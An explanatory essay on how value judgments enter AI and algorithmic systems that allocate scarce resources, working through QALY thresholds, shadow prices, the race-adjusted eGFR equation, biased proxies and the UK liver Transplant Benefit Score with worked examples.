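# Value judgments built into AI systems that allocate scarce resources

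## What an allocation objective contains and where value judgments enter it

An allocation system is software that decides, or helps staff decide, who gets something in short supply, such as a donor kidney, an intensive-care bed, a place in supported housing or a cash grant. Some are little more than a table of points. Others solve large optimisation problems, and agencies are starting to consider language models for the same work. All of them need a basis for ranking some people ahead of others. The *objective* is the quantity that the designers want the system to maximise or minimise.

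Suppose a hospital has one free intensive-care bed and two patients who will both die without it. The hospital tells its system to do the most good. These are made-up figures:

| With the bed | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival | 90% | 60% |
| Years of life after survival | 5 | 10 |
| Quality of those years (1 = full health) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Expected lives saved | 0.9 | 0.6 |
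| Expected years of life | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Expected years, adjusted for quality | 4.05 | 3.0 |

Patient A should get the bed if good is measured in lives saved, patient B if it is measured in years of life, and patient A if it is measured in quality-adjusted years. The choice changes with the measure, even though the information about both patients stays the same.

Hospitals faced this problem during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Ethical triage during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a paper written for neurosurgeons, points out that a rule to maximise benefits still leaves open whether to count lives or life-years. *Among equity and dignity*, a review of European ethical guidelines, found ten that appealed to utility, but they counted different things: lives saved, years of life saved, or years in relation to quality of life and the patient's capacity to benefit. Two hospitals that both sought the greatest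 benefit could therefore have followed their guidelines and chosen different patients.

### The parts of an allocation problem

In *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) break an optimisation problem into the decisions open to the system (who gets the bed), the objective, and the *constraints*, which are the limits every decision must respect (there is only one bed). They argue that writing an objective involves value judgments because somebody has to choose which goals to quantify and how much each one matters. Constraints can also carry values, since designers often use them to guarantee a minimum ethical standard, commonly one of fairness. An auditor who reads only the objective will therefore miss part of the policy.

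It also matters which goal the system optimises and which it treats as a constraint. *Approaches to the Algorithmic Allocation of Public Resources* (Esnaashari, Bright and colleagues, 2023), a review of 75 papers on allocation algorithms, describes two ways to set up the problem of allocating hospital beds in a pandemic. A designer can take the number of beds as given and try to cut waiting times or raise survival, or can fix an acceptable waiting time and minimise the number of beds, as one group did for a hospital in Wuhan. When waiting time is only a constraint, the system gives no value to reducing it further once the average meets the limit.

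Most of the health examples measure benefit in *quality-adjusted life years*, or QALYs. NICE, the body that decides which treatments the National Health Service in England should fund, equates one QALY with a year of life in perfect health; a longer time in worse health can also equal one QALY. A 2026 briefing from POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, gives the example of a hypothetical patient who would live three years at a quality of life of 0.61 without a treatment, or five years at 0.97 with it. These come to 1.83 and 4.85 QALYs, so the treatment gains her 3.02.

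A *cost-effectiveness threshold* is the most that a decision-maker will pay for one more unit of benefit. NICE now uses £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY when it appraises medicines. *Opportunity cost* is the benefit lost by not using a resource elsewhere. If A gets the bed, the opportunity cost is the 3.0 QALYs that B would have had. When the resource is money, the people who lose out are harder to identify, but they still exist. POST reports researchers' warning that if the threshold is too high, other NHS patients could lose more health than the new treatment produces. A *welfare weight* is how much a unit of benefit to one person counts relative to the same benefit to another.

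### Prediction and valuation

In the table for the two patients, the chance of survival and the years of life are *predictions*, claims about what will happen that can be checked against later records. The choice to count years rather than lives is a *valuation*, a claim about how good an outcome would be, which patient records cannot settle.

*Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) traces this separation to the pioneers of medical decision analysis in the 1950s. Decision analysts keep the probability of an outcome separate from its *utility*, a measure of how much someone values it. The paper's example is a 14-year-old boy, short for his age, whose growth-hormone level is low by American standards but normal in many other countries. Everyone involved could accept the same forecast (perhaps 2 cm of extra height after two years of daily injections,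 with a small risk of side effects) and still disagree about treating him. The boy may think even a chance of 2 cm is worth the trouble. His doctor may disagree, and the insurer and the drug company may each value the outcome differently.

The two are not always easy to separate. Patient B's quality score of 0.5, though it looks like a measurement, also reflects how the public values different health states. POST explains that patients answer a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety, and a formula then uses those public values to convert the answers into a single number. A system that takes in QALYs as data therefore contains a value judgment before anyone writes its objective.

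A designer can also build a very good predictor without deciding how to value the outcomes it predicts. In *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) imagine a school that can fund help for some of its students with an exam they need to graduate. The school trains a model on past students to predict when the help will work, and uses its predictions to decide which new students to admit. However accurate the model is, it doesn't measure how much each student would gain from passing, and its accuracy doesn't determine how the school should distribute the help among them.

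### Equal weights are also a choice

A designer who would rather stay out of all this may decide to weight nobody and simply maximise the average. Rosenfeld and Xu set out what that amounts to, using a standard formula from welfare economics:

welfare = average over all people of (*w* × *u*)

Here *u* is the benefit that a person gets from a given allocation and *w* is that person's welfare weight, which somebody has to choose. Leaving *w* out gives the same result as setting it to 1 for everyone. Training a model to maximise accuracy, the usual target in machine learning, maximises this formula with *u* equal to 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and with equal weights for everyone. This assumes that a correct prediction is worth the same to each person, which is an odd assumption when one patient has a curable cancer and another has a mild rash.

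A weight of 1 makes QALYs equal, but people have unequal numbers of QALYs to gain, so an appeal to equality does not settle the choice of weight. In the hospital case, A always gets the bed, partly because B would live the extra years in poor health, so each one counts for half. POST notes that weighting every QALY equally can disadvantage patients who start in worse health. A coin toss would also treat A and B equally, and it would give B an even chance of getting the bed.

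These alternatives reflect three familiar principles. Maximising benefit, as *Lifetime QALY prioritarianism in priority setting* states it, directs resources to wherever they produce the greater health gain. Priority to the worst off directs them to those who would be worse off without help. Equal treatment, as *Emergency department triage* describes it, gives everyone an equal chance of care, for instance by serving people in order of arrival. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* observes that maximising benefit and helping the worst off often conflict. An objective has to strike some balance between them, even if its designer never thought about it.

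Since 2022, POST reports, NICE has multiplied QALY gains by 1.2 for moderately severe conditions and by 1.7 for highly severe ones. NICE uses these weights to appraise treatments, not to choose between patients on a ward, but applying them to A and B shows that the size of the weight can change who gets the bed. At a weight of 1.2, B's 3.0 QALYs would become 3.6 and A would keep the bed. At 1.7, they would become 5.1 and B would get it.

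Equal weights need a justification, just as weights of 1.2 and 1.7 do. This doesn't make equal weights wrong, and many people would defend them.

### Where values enter: the example of eGFR

Many value choices come before or after the objective. Yu and colleagues show this with a regression equation that they say is so simple it hardly counts as AI. The equation calculates the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how well the kidneys work, from the level of creatinine in the blood. Doctors use eGFR because measuring the rate directly is burdensome. It helps them diagnose kidney disease, adjust drug doses and decide who is eligible for a transplant.

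The first choice was which data to use. Most of the original study groups consisted of Black and White participants, and nobody knew how well the equation would work for others. The target was accuracy, meaning closeness to the directly measured rate, and somebody had to decide how to measure it and how much error to tolerate. Somebody also had to choose the inputs. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting for age, sex and race, with race recorded only as Black or non-Black. The remaining choices were the cut-off, which turns a continuous estimate into a yes or a no, and what the estimate would be used for, because an error that hardly matters for one decision may matter a great deal for another.

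The equation included race because it improved accuracy, which was reasonable given the target. The choice affected who got a transplant, whether or not the equation's developers had any view about transplants. According to slides from SRTR (2024), the US registry of transplant recipients, the adjustment made Black patients' kidneys appear healthier by giving them a higher eGFR than non-Black patients with the same creatinine, age and sex. A candidate's eGFR could start their waiting time only once it fell to 20 mL/min. A Black patient who scored 22 with the adjustment but would have scored 19 without it was not yet earning waiting time, while a non-Black patient of the same age and sex with the same creatinine was.

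OPTN, the US organ transplant network, banned the race-inclusive formulas in July 2022. In January 2023 it introduced a policy to restore the waiting time Black candidates had lost, and its rules require every kidney transplant programme to check each of its candidates for eligibility (OPTN, 2025). HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* reports on a March 2026 study by Khazanchi and colleagues, who counted 21,119 candidates with corrected waiting times by June 2025. The American Kidney Fund puts the average correction at just over a year and a half, and the associated rise at about five more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black patients. The study was quasi-experimental, so the rise may also have other causes. The lost time is not in much doubt, because programmes had to document the eGFR readings behind each correction.

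The replacement equation leaves race out. Yu and colleagues describe the task force that recommended it as balancing performance against equity. That balancing is also a value judgment, but this time people could see it and argue with it.

### Optimisers, scoring rules and language models

How easily an outsider can find such choices depends on what kind of system it is.

An *explicit optimiser* has a written objective and written constraints, and searches for the allocation that does best on them. At least 60% of the papers that Esnaashari and colleagues reviewed took this approach, including one that planned a mass evacuation at sea to maximise the number of survivors. Anyone with access to the specification can read what the system maximises, but that goal may not have been justified. Only 32% of the 75 papers gave ethical grounds for their choice of goal, by argument, by consulting experts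 or by citing guidelines, and only three checked their system for bias.

A *scoring rule* gives each person a number and sorts people by it or applies a cut-off. Some scoring rules add up questionnaire points. Others use a trained model, such as a neural network that ranks liver patients by predicted survival after transplantation. Even when nobody can follow the network's inner workings, its developers know what they trained it to predict, so that target can be examined for value judgments. The target may not match what the designers say they want. The patient with the best predicted survival after a transplant might have lived for years without one, so ranking patients by survival after transplantation can produce a different order from ranking them by how much they benefit from it.

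The target may also be a *proxy*, a measured quantity used in place of the one of interest. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) describes an algorithm that selected patients for extra care using past medical spending as a proxy for need. It underestimated the needs of Black patients, who used fewer services even when they had insurance. The paper also describes IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments by how much they lengthened life, without considering quality of life. A doctor who knew this could discuss it with the patient, but one who saw only the ranking could easily take it for a medical fact.

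A *language model* has no written objective for the allocation. Its developers first trained it to predict the next word in a large body of text and then adjusted it to the preferences of human raters (for InstructGPT, a predecessor of GPT-4, about 40 contractors). Neither stage yields a formula for weighing one patient against another, so the only way to find out how the model weighs them is to test it. The user's instructions can also shift the answer. Yu and colleagues, for example, steered GPT-4 to take the viewpoints of the boy's doctor, his insurer and his parents in turn.

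Tests may find little to infer. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) had two language models each rank real households seeking homeless services in St. Louis twice, using the same data. Agreement between a model's two rankings ranged from 0.03 to 0.48, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. Agreement with the official vulnerability scores was close to zero. Privacy rules limited the researchers to small models they could run on their own machines, so these figures are weak evidence about today's strongest systems.

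Larger models behaved more steadily in a simpler task with ten pairs of households. When they saw only each household's predicted risk of becoming homeless again, every model but one consistently gave the better housing to the lower-risk household, although US homeless services officially put the most vulnerable first.

*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, separates two checks that a buyer could run before trusting a ranking. The first looks for cycles within a run, where the model ranks person A above B, B above C, and C above A. The second measures how much the ranking changes when the whole procedure is run again. Of the three models in the study, Llama did best on the first check and Qwen on the second, so passing one doesn't guarantee passing the other. A model that always ranked the same group of people last, without contradicting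 itself, would pass both.

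## Finding the price an objective puts on a unit of benefit

A system that spends a limited budget on health has to reject some programmes, and the cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) at which it starts rejecting them is the price it puts on a QALY. This price is sometimes written in the code, but otherwise an auditor has to work it out from the budget or from a cut-off on a risk score.

*Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (Chen and Hooker, 2022) describes one way to build such a system, in which a trained model predicts what each person would gain and an optimiser then chooses the allocation. The optimiser needs a budget but no threshold, although every budget corresponds to a threshold.

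### Deriving the threshold from a budget

Suppose a health service has £10m and wants to gain as many QALYs as it can from these five made-up programmes:

| Programme | Cost | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY | Running total of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £2m | 400 | £5,000 | £2m |
| B | £3m | 200 | £15,000 | £5m |
| C | £5m | 200 | £25,000 | £10m |
| D | £4m | 125 | £32,000 | £14m |
| E | £6m | 120 | £50,000 | £20m |

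A, B and C use up the budget and yield 800 QALYs, and no other affordable selection yields more. The service can find them by funding programmes in order of cost per QALY, lowest first, until the money runs out. The last programme it funds costs £25,000 per QALY and the first it turns down costs £32,000, so any threshold between the two leads to the same decisions.

The general proof uses a *Lagrangian*, a standard device for maximising something under a limit. Let *q* be the QALYs that a programme gains, *c* its cost, *x* the share of it that the service funds (from 0 to 1) and *B* the budget. The service wants the largest total of *xq* that keeps the total of *xc* within *B*. The Lagrangian adds any unspent money to the objective, at a rate of *λ* QALYs per pound:

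*L* = Σ *xq* + *λ*(*B* − Σ *xc*)

Collecting the terms for each programme gives:

*L* = *λB* + Σ *x*(*q* − *λc*)

Funding a programme raises *L* only if *q* is greater than *λc*, or equivalently if its cost per QALY, *c*/*q*, is less than 1/*λ*. The service should therefore fund only the programmes that cost less than 1/*λ* per QALY, and all of them, with *λ* set so that spending just fits the budget. This *λ* is the budget's *shadow price*, the number of QALYs that one more pound would buy, and its inverse is the threshold. Van Baal, Morton and Severens reach the same result for two groups of patients in *Health care input constraints and cost effectiveness analysis decision rules* (2018). At the best allocation, the last QALY costs 1/*λ* in both groups.

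In the example, an extra pound would go to D and buy 1/32,000 of a QALY, while cutting a pound would take it from C and lose 1/25,000 of a QALY. With a budget of £8m, the service would fund only part of C, and the threshold would be exactly £25,000.

If a designer hard-codes the threshold, it no longer depends on the budget. At a threshold of £100,000, the system approves all five programmes, which together cost £20m. If it pays for them in the order the requests arrive, and D and E come first, those two use up the £10m budget and yield 245 QALYs instead of 800. At a threshold of £20,000, the system approves only A and B, leaves £5m unspent and forgoes the 200 QALYs from C. An auditor who checks approvals one at a time will find nothing wrong in either case, because each decision follows the threshold. To find the mistake, the auditor has to compare the total cost of the approved programmes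 with the budget.

The proof assumes that the service can fund part of a programme. If programmes are all or nothing, the cut-off is only approximate. With £9m, the best choice would be A, B and D, which would yield 725 QALYs, because C no longer fits alongside A and B. No threshold would select that combination, since any threshold that includes D also includes C.

Resources other than money may also be scarce. Van Baal and colleagues imagine a health authority that has $2m for an operation such as knee replacement but too few doctors to spend more than $1m of it on staff. An ordinary operation costs $10,000, including $8,000 for staff. A robot-assisted one costs $20,000, including $5,000 for staff. Each yields one QALY. Without the staff shortage, the authority would do 200 ordinary operations. With the shortage, the best plan is roughly 90 ordinary and 55 robot-assisted operations, for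 about 145 QALYs.

This problem has two shadow prices, one for money in general and one for money spent on staff. Van Baal and colleagues' formula counts each dollar of staff spending as about $4.33. They then add a newer robot that costs $25,000 per operation, of which only $1,000 is for staff. Without the staff adjustment, it has the highest cost per QALY of the three options. With the adjustment, it costs about $28,300 per QALY, against about $36,700 for each of the others, so the authority should buy it. A system that allocates nurses' time or beds as well as cash needs the same correction.

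### Net monetary benefit

Once there is a threshold, the decision on each programme comes down to a subtraction:

net monetary benefit = (threshold × QALYs gained) − cost

A positive result means the programme is worth funding. At a threshold of £30,000 per QALY, A scores £10m, B £3m and C £1m, while D scores −£0.25m and E −£2.4m. Dividing these results by the threshold converts them to QALYs, giving the *net health benefit*. For D, that is a loss of about 8 QALYs.

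The price can be hard to spot in code. An objective of 3 × QALYs − 0.0001 × cost implies a threshold of £30,000 per QALY, which is the first weight divided by the second. The symbol *λ* can also mislead, because its meaning varies between papers. In van Baal and colleagues' equations it means QALYs per dollar, but in *Value‐based pricing*, a study of drug funding in Ontario, it means dollars per QALY. Chen and Hooker use it in a design that trains a model to minimise prediction error minus *λ* times welfare, where it sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for more welfare. Anyone auditing such a system should check the units before comparing its *λ* with a published threshold.

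### Prices hidden in a probability cut-off

Many medical systems never handle a cost at all. They predict a probability and recommend treatment for everyone above a cut-off, but the cut-off still implies a price. Suppose a treatment costs £30,000 and gives a patient 5 QALYs if it works and nothing if it fails. A patient with a 20% chance of success can expect to gain 1 QALY, so treating that patient costs £30,000 per QALY. A rule that treats only above 20% therefore implies a threshold of £30,000. With a cut-off of 6%, the patient on the borderline can expect 0.3 QALYs, and the implied threshold is £100,000. In general:

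implied threshold = cost ÷ (cut-off probability × QALYs gained if the treatment works)

Classification software often uses a cut-off of 50% unless somebody changes it. Here that would imply £12,000 per QALY, a price that nobody chose.

If the treatment can harm the people it fails to help, the expected harm must be subtracted from the expected gain. For example, if a patient loses a quarter of a QALY when the treatment fails, the 20% cut-off implies £37,500 per QALY and the 6% cut-off about £460,000. The second figure is so high because, at 6% odds, the expected harm nearly cancels the expected gain.

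Researchers who evaluate prediction models usually express the same choice as a ratio of harms. In *Decision curve analysis revisited*, treatment is worthwhile when the probability of disease exceeds *L*/(*L* + *P*), where *L* is the loss from treating someone who doesn't have the disease and *P* is the profit from treating someone who does. A cut-off of 5%, an example from *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, implies that an untreated case is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. The two approaches agree. At £30,000 per QALY, a success in the earlier QALY example is worth £150,000, or £120,000 after paying for the treatment, while a failure loses £30,000. The ratio of profit to loss is four to one, which gives a cut-off of 20%.

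In practice *L* often mixes money with health. *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds*, a paper on AI for mammography screening, discusses a prostate biopsy whose losses include surgical and laboratory costs, discomfort and the risks of the procedure. Adding a laboratory bill to a patient's discomfort requires a threshold, meaning a rate of exchange between money and health.

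*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* advises researchers to choose the cut-off in advance, after consulting clinical experts and patient focus groups, and to consider a range because no single value is likely to suit every setting. This is sensible for harms that patients weigh differently, but less obviously right for costs that fall on a shared budget. If one clinic uses a cut-off of 20% for the £30,000 treatment and another uses 6%, moving the money for one borderline patient from the second clinic to the first would lose 0.3 QALYs at the second and gain about 1 at the first.

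### Limits on intensive care

Wilkinson, Petrou and Savulescu (2018), in *Expensive care?*, ran the calculation in the other direction. They took a threshold of £30,000 per QALY, which British decision-makers already used for drugs, and asked how small a chance of survival would still justify intensive care. They assumed that the patient would die without it, and that stopping treatment would cost nothing:

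lowest chance of survival = cost ÷ (threshold × years of survival × quality of life)

Twenty days at £1,300 a day cost £26,000. If survivors live 10 years in full health, the lowest chance of survival that justifies the cost is about 9%. American figures of $3,000 a day and $100,000 per QALY give 6%. For a newborn with 70 years ahead, the British figure drops to about 1%, because the cost is spread over more years of life.

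The same formula gives limits on cost, duration and quality. The service should spend at most £300,000 on an adult who is sure to survive for 10 years in full health, which pays for 231 days of intensive care. With a 10% chance of survival, the limit is 23 days for the adult and 162 for a newborn. Three months of intensive care followed by 10 years of life costs more than £30,000 per QALY if the quality of those years is below about 0.4.

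Some of the results are hard to accept. One estimate that Wilkinson and colleagues use puts residential care for a young adult with a severe brain injury at £42,853 a year, while a year in full health is worth £30,000 at this threshold. If the formula counts the cost of care, it could rule out any life-saving treatment for a person who is certain to need such care for life, however good that life is. Wilkinson and colleagues leave open whether the formula should count this cost. Some people regard long-term care as a minimum that everyone should have regardless of disability, and on that view its cost may not belong in the calculation.

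One reason to reject such limits is the *rule of rescue*, the idea that doctors have a special duty to save the identifiable patient in front of them. Wilkinson and colleagues reply that following it means fewer patients get treatment that helps them. It can also produce odd results, such as a health service refusing a patient chemotherapy because of the cost, then spending more on intensive care when the patient gets worse. Even someone who accepts the rule is unlikely to want unlimited spending, so in practice it amounts to a higher threshold for rescue.

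This last reply is the most useful to a designer because it turns the objection into a number that people can argue about. For example, NICE accepts £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY for some highly specialised treatments, and *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue* estimates that each QALY gained at those prices probably displaces between 6 and 60 QALYs elsewhere.

Critics may also say that thresholds should guide choices between treatments, not between patients. Wilkinson and colleagues answer that choosing between treatments already involves choosing between patients, since a health service that funds a new drug for breast cancer but not one for prostate cancer favours one group of patients over another. Doctors also already offer surgery and transplants according to prognosis. This argument is more convincing for the chance of survival than for quality of life. Wilkinson and colleagues accept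 that refusing treatment because a patient will live with a poor quality of life may be more unfair than refusing it because it will probably fail. Many people would call refusal based on quality of life discrimination against disabled patients.

Another practical difficulty is that doctors often cannot tell whether a patient's chance of survival is 5% or 15%. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that good survival data exist for some groups, such as extremely premature babies, and that a rough range is sometimes enough. Doctors who refuse treatment as inappropriate already rely on equally uncertain forecasts.

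Their main argument is about consistency. If a health service rejects drugs that cost more than £30,000 per QALY, it needs a reason to ignore that threshold in intensive care. They do not defend the threshold itself, and a reader who finds the 9% limit unacceptable could just as well conclude that the threshold is wrong for drugs. Halving the threshold to £15,000 per QALY raises the limit from 9% to 17%.

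### What the health system can buy and what people would pay

People who propose a threshold may be answering either of two questions. *Country-Level Cost-Effectiveness Thresholds* (Woods, Revill and colleagues, 2016) uses *k* for the size of the health budget cut that would cause patients to lose one QALY. This is the opportunity-cost threshold, and it is a matter of fact, though difficult to measure. The paper uses *v* for the value of a QALY in terms of the other things people could buy. Researchers estimate *v* by asking people what they would pay for better health, or from the extra wages workers receive for dangerous jobs.

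*The value of health and well-being from a societal perspective* gives a decision rule in which the threshold times the gain must exceed the cost. The rule has the same form whether the threshold is *k* or *v*, so an auditor can't tell from the code alone which one the designer meant.

The case for *k* rests on limited budgets. If the health service cannot spend more, each new programme displaces something else, and only a comparison with *k* shows whether patients gain overall. The case for *v* is strongest when the money comes from outside the health budget, because taxpayers or patients then give up other consumption, and *k* does not measure how much that matters to them. OHE, a British health-economics research organisation, describes the total budget as flexible under the willingness-to-pay approach, at least in theory (OHE, 2020). That makes *v* the natural figure for deciding how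 large the budget should be.

Programme D shows the difference. Suppose people would pay £60,000 for a QALY. If the government offers an extra £4m, D is well worth funding, since its 125 QALYs are worth £7.5m. If D has to be funded from the existing £10m, the service must take £4m from C and loses 160 QALYs to gain 125.

Estimates of *v* tend to be higher than estimates of *k*, according to *The marginal benefits of healthcare spending in the Netherlands*. Woods and colleagues suggest as reasons that raising taxes for health care has economic costs of its own, and that people may be willing to pay more for their own health than for a stranger's. A designer who uses *v* where *k* is needed will therefore usually set the threshold too high, creating the risk to other patients that POST described. iDSI (2015), an international network that advises governments on health priorities, adds that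 health inequalities are likely to get worse where the assessments focus on new and costly treatments.

*Population-health impact of new drugs* (Naci, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) estimated the net health effect in England of 183 new drugs that NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020, using sales to estimate patient numbers. The drugs produced about 3.75 million QALYs, at an extra cost of £75.1bn. At £15,000 per QALY, the paper's estimate of *k*, the same money could have produced 5 million QALYs in other NHS services, a net loss of about 1.25 million. One of the drugs, trastuzumab for advanced stomach cancer, cost £43,206 per QALY, so on these figures other patients lost 2.88 QALYs for each one it produced.

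The 5 million is a calculated figure, and nobody observed which services went without funding. The drugs cost about £20,000 per QALY on average, so the overall result is a loss if *k* is below that and a gain if it is above. Naci and colleagues found a gain when they tried £30,000. The four estimates of *k* listed in *The cost-per-QALY threshold in England* run from £5,000 to £18,317, so all of them imply a loss. However, they come from one core group of researchers, which makes them weaker evidence than four independent studies would be. A net loss looks more likely than not, but its size is uncertain.

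The British government has used both kinds of threshold. *Resource allocation in public sector programmes* reports the health department's estimate of *k* as £15,000, while *Projected health and economic effects of the increase in childhood obesity* uses the Treasury's figure of £70,000 for the wider social value of a QALY. A threshold may also serve largely unrelated aims. When the government raised NICE's range in April 2026, NICE described support for the life-sciences industry as one purpose of the change. Edwards (2026), in *Why raising NHS spending on new drugs by 25%*, had already objected that the increase would leave less money for existing services and prevention.

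Using *k* instead of *v* causes the opposite mistake. In the five-programme example, a finance ministry that valued a QALY at the service's threshold of, say, £28,000 would refuse the extra £4m for D, even though the public would be willing to pay for it.

Both figures have problems. In surveys, the amount people say they would pay does not rise in proportion to the QALYs on offer, and *Willingness to pay for a quality-adjusted life year for depressive disorders* concludes that a uniform price may not be suitable. A designer who wants *v* may therefore have to decide which size of gain and which illness the price refers to.

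One difficulty with *k* is that it describes small changes in spending. A new £6m programme would displace all of C and a third of B, losing about 267 QALYs, or one QALY per £22,500. This seems to call for a lower threshold for large programmes, but *The ethics of aggregation in cost-effectiveness analysis* argues against lowering it, on the grounds that the link between a programme's size and its opportunity cost largely disappears when the programme's effects are considered separately instead of added together.

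The derivation also assumes that the service already spends its budget well. *Aligning opportunity cost and net benefit criteria* considers a service that could expand a programme costing $5,000 per QALY by cutting one that costs $1m per QALY. Funding a new drug in that service would displace care that costs $20,000 per QALY, so the drug looks worthwhile if it costs less than that per QALY. But to do as much good as the reallocation, it would have to cost no more than about $4,000 per QALY. The stricter figure suits a decision-maker who can cut the wasteful programme, but one who can only accept or refuse the drug has to compare it with the care it would actually displace.

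## Listing the other value choices in the objective

Two systems can put the same price on a QALY and still choose different patients, because they count different outcomes, over different periods or for different people. An auditor who has found the price can find most of the remaining value choices by asking seven questions:

| Question | Where to look | What a blank amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Which outcome does the system count, and through which proxy? | The quantity that the model predicts | Whatever the available data happen to record |
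| Over what time horizon? | The follow-up period in the data, or a cap in the formula | Nothing counts after the data end |
| At what discount rate? | A yearly factor on later benefits and costs | 0%, so a benefit in 50 years counts as much as one today |
| With whose quality-of-life weights? | The source of any QALY figures | A year of life counts the same in any state of health |
| With what welfare weights or severity bonus? | Multipliers on the benefit | A weight of 1 for everyone |
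| For which population? | Eligibility rules and the records behind the model | People missing from the records count for nothing |
| Under which hard constraints? | Filters and priority tiers that come before the ranking | Everyone competes for everything |

Developers often leave some of these settings blank, and the last column shows the choice they make by doing so. For each question, the auditor should write down the answer and then work out who would move up or down the list under the most common alternative. Published documents may not help much. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, point out that public information about the UK's liver scheme emphasized the model's inputs, although the quantity a model predicts often matters more for fairness.

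### How the Transplant Benefit Score works

NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) is the rulebook of the public body that runs organ donation in the UK. It traces the liver scheme to a working group that began in November 2013 to look for the method with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins it. A year later the group recommended ranking patients by *transplant benefit*, the difference between how long a patient can expect to live with a particular liver and how long without a transplant. The scheme started in March 2018 and covers livers from donors after brain death. For each liver, it works like this:

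1. NHS Blood and Transplant offers the liver to groups with absolute priority, starting with *super-urgent* patients, who will not live long without a transplant. Patients with hepatoblastoma, a rare childhood cancer, and patients who need several organs come next. If the liver is suitable for splitting, children and small adults have first claim on part of it.
2. If the liver reaches the ordinary adult list, a random draw sends it to one of two queues. It has a 90% chance of going to patients with chronic liver disease or liver cancer, and a 10% chance of going to patients with less common conditions, who queue by waiting time.
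3. In the larger queue, the software keeps only patients with a compatible blood group whose weight is within 20 kg of the donor's.
4. A statistical model predicts each patient's survival over the next five years without a transplant, from characteristics such as age, diagnosis and blood tests.
5. Another model predicts the same patient's survival over five years with this liver, which also depends on the donor's age, diabetes and cause of death.
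6. The software subtracts survival without a transplant from survival with one. The result is the *Transplant Benefit Score*, and the patient with the highest score gets the offer.

In symbols, let *S*₁(*t*) be the patient's chance of being alive on day *t* with the liver and *S*₀(*t*) the chance without it. Then:

score = Σ [*S*₁(*t*) − *S*₀(*t*)], over the roughly 1,826 days in five years

Adding up the daily chances of being alive gives the expected number of days alive, so the score is the number of extra days the patient can expect within five years.

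Survival without a transplant is harder to predict, because nobody can observe how long a transplanted patient would have lived without the operation. Between 2006 and 2016, livers generally went to the patients in greatest need, so those who left the list for a transplant were often close to death. Counting them only as survivors up to that point would make waiting look safer than it was. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021) explains that the original model corrected for this with statistical weights. It also reports that few patients are still waiting after two years, so for the updated model the statisticians estimated the rest of the five-year survival curve using other registries.

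### Which outcome the system counts

The score counts days alive but does not account for how the patient feels on those days. *NLOS*, a response from PSC Support, a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis (a disease of the bile ducts), objects that the scoring does not adequately reflect the burden on these patients. An illness that causes years of misery but does not soon threaten the patient's life will earn few points. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint submission with other charities, asked NHS Blood and Transplant to take quality of life into account and to have the calculation peer reviewed.

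Even a designer who cares only about survival has to choose which survival outcome to use. Under a "sickest first" rule, the next liver goes to the patient most likely to die without one. *Benefit in liver transplantation*, a survey of staff, patients and students, notes that such patients are extremely ill by the time they get a liver and often survive less well afterwards. Ranking by survival after the transplant avoids this problem but passes over people who will soon die. Ranking by transplant benefit combines the two considerations but requires two predictions instead of one.

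Another value choice is when to start counting survival. According to *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, the UK judges its offering scheme by survival from registration on the waiting list, not from the transplant. If only survival after the transplant counted, a scheme could improve its results by letting the sickest patients die while they waited.

If the data don't include the outcome a designer wants, the system needs a proxy. The best-known failure is the American care-management algorithm mentioned earlier, which used medical spending as a proxy for medical need. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined its scores for about 6,000 Black and 43,500 White patients at one large hospital. Patients in the top 3% of scores automatically became candidates for a programme of extra help.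 At that cut-off, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score.

The algorithm predicted costs accurately for both Black and White patients. But the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so Black patients received lower scores than equally sick White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then worked with the developer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which cut the disparity by 84%. New York's regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum sold the algorithm, and told it to stop using the algorithm unless it could show that the algorithm was free of racial bias.

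Spending is a tempting proxy for medical need because insurers already record it for every patient, and sick people tend to cost more. It is the right target for a programme whose only aim is to save money. An auditor can test the proxy by taking people with the same score and comparing a more direct measure of need, such as the number of chronic illnesses, across groups. The test also works for other proxies, provided that the direct measure does not have the same flaw as the proxy. A count of diagnoses, like spending, will be too low for people who rarely see a doctor.

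### How far ahead the system looks

A five-year horizon limits the credit that a young patient can get for a long life. These two liver patients are made up, and for simplicity their survival times are certain:

| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life without a transplant | 3 | 0.5 |
| Years of life with a transplant | 40 | 12 |
| Gain within 5 years | 2 | 4.5 |
| Gain within 10 years | 7 | 9.5 |
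| Gain within 15 years | 12 | 11.5 |
| Gain over a lifetime | 37 | 11.5 |

The older patient ranks first at any horizon shorter than 14.5 years, and the younger patient ranks first at any longer one. A patient who was sure to live for exactly five years without a transplant would score zero, even if a new liver would add 40 years of life.

In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group objected that the five-year cap "underestimates the gain in life years" for younger patients. Narayanan and colleagues, who quote this objection, say the developers chose five years because they had ready access to follow-up data of that length but not longer.

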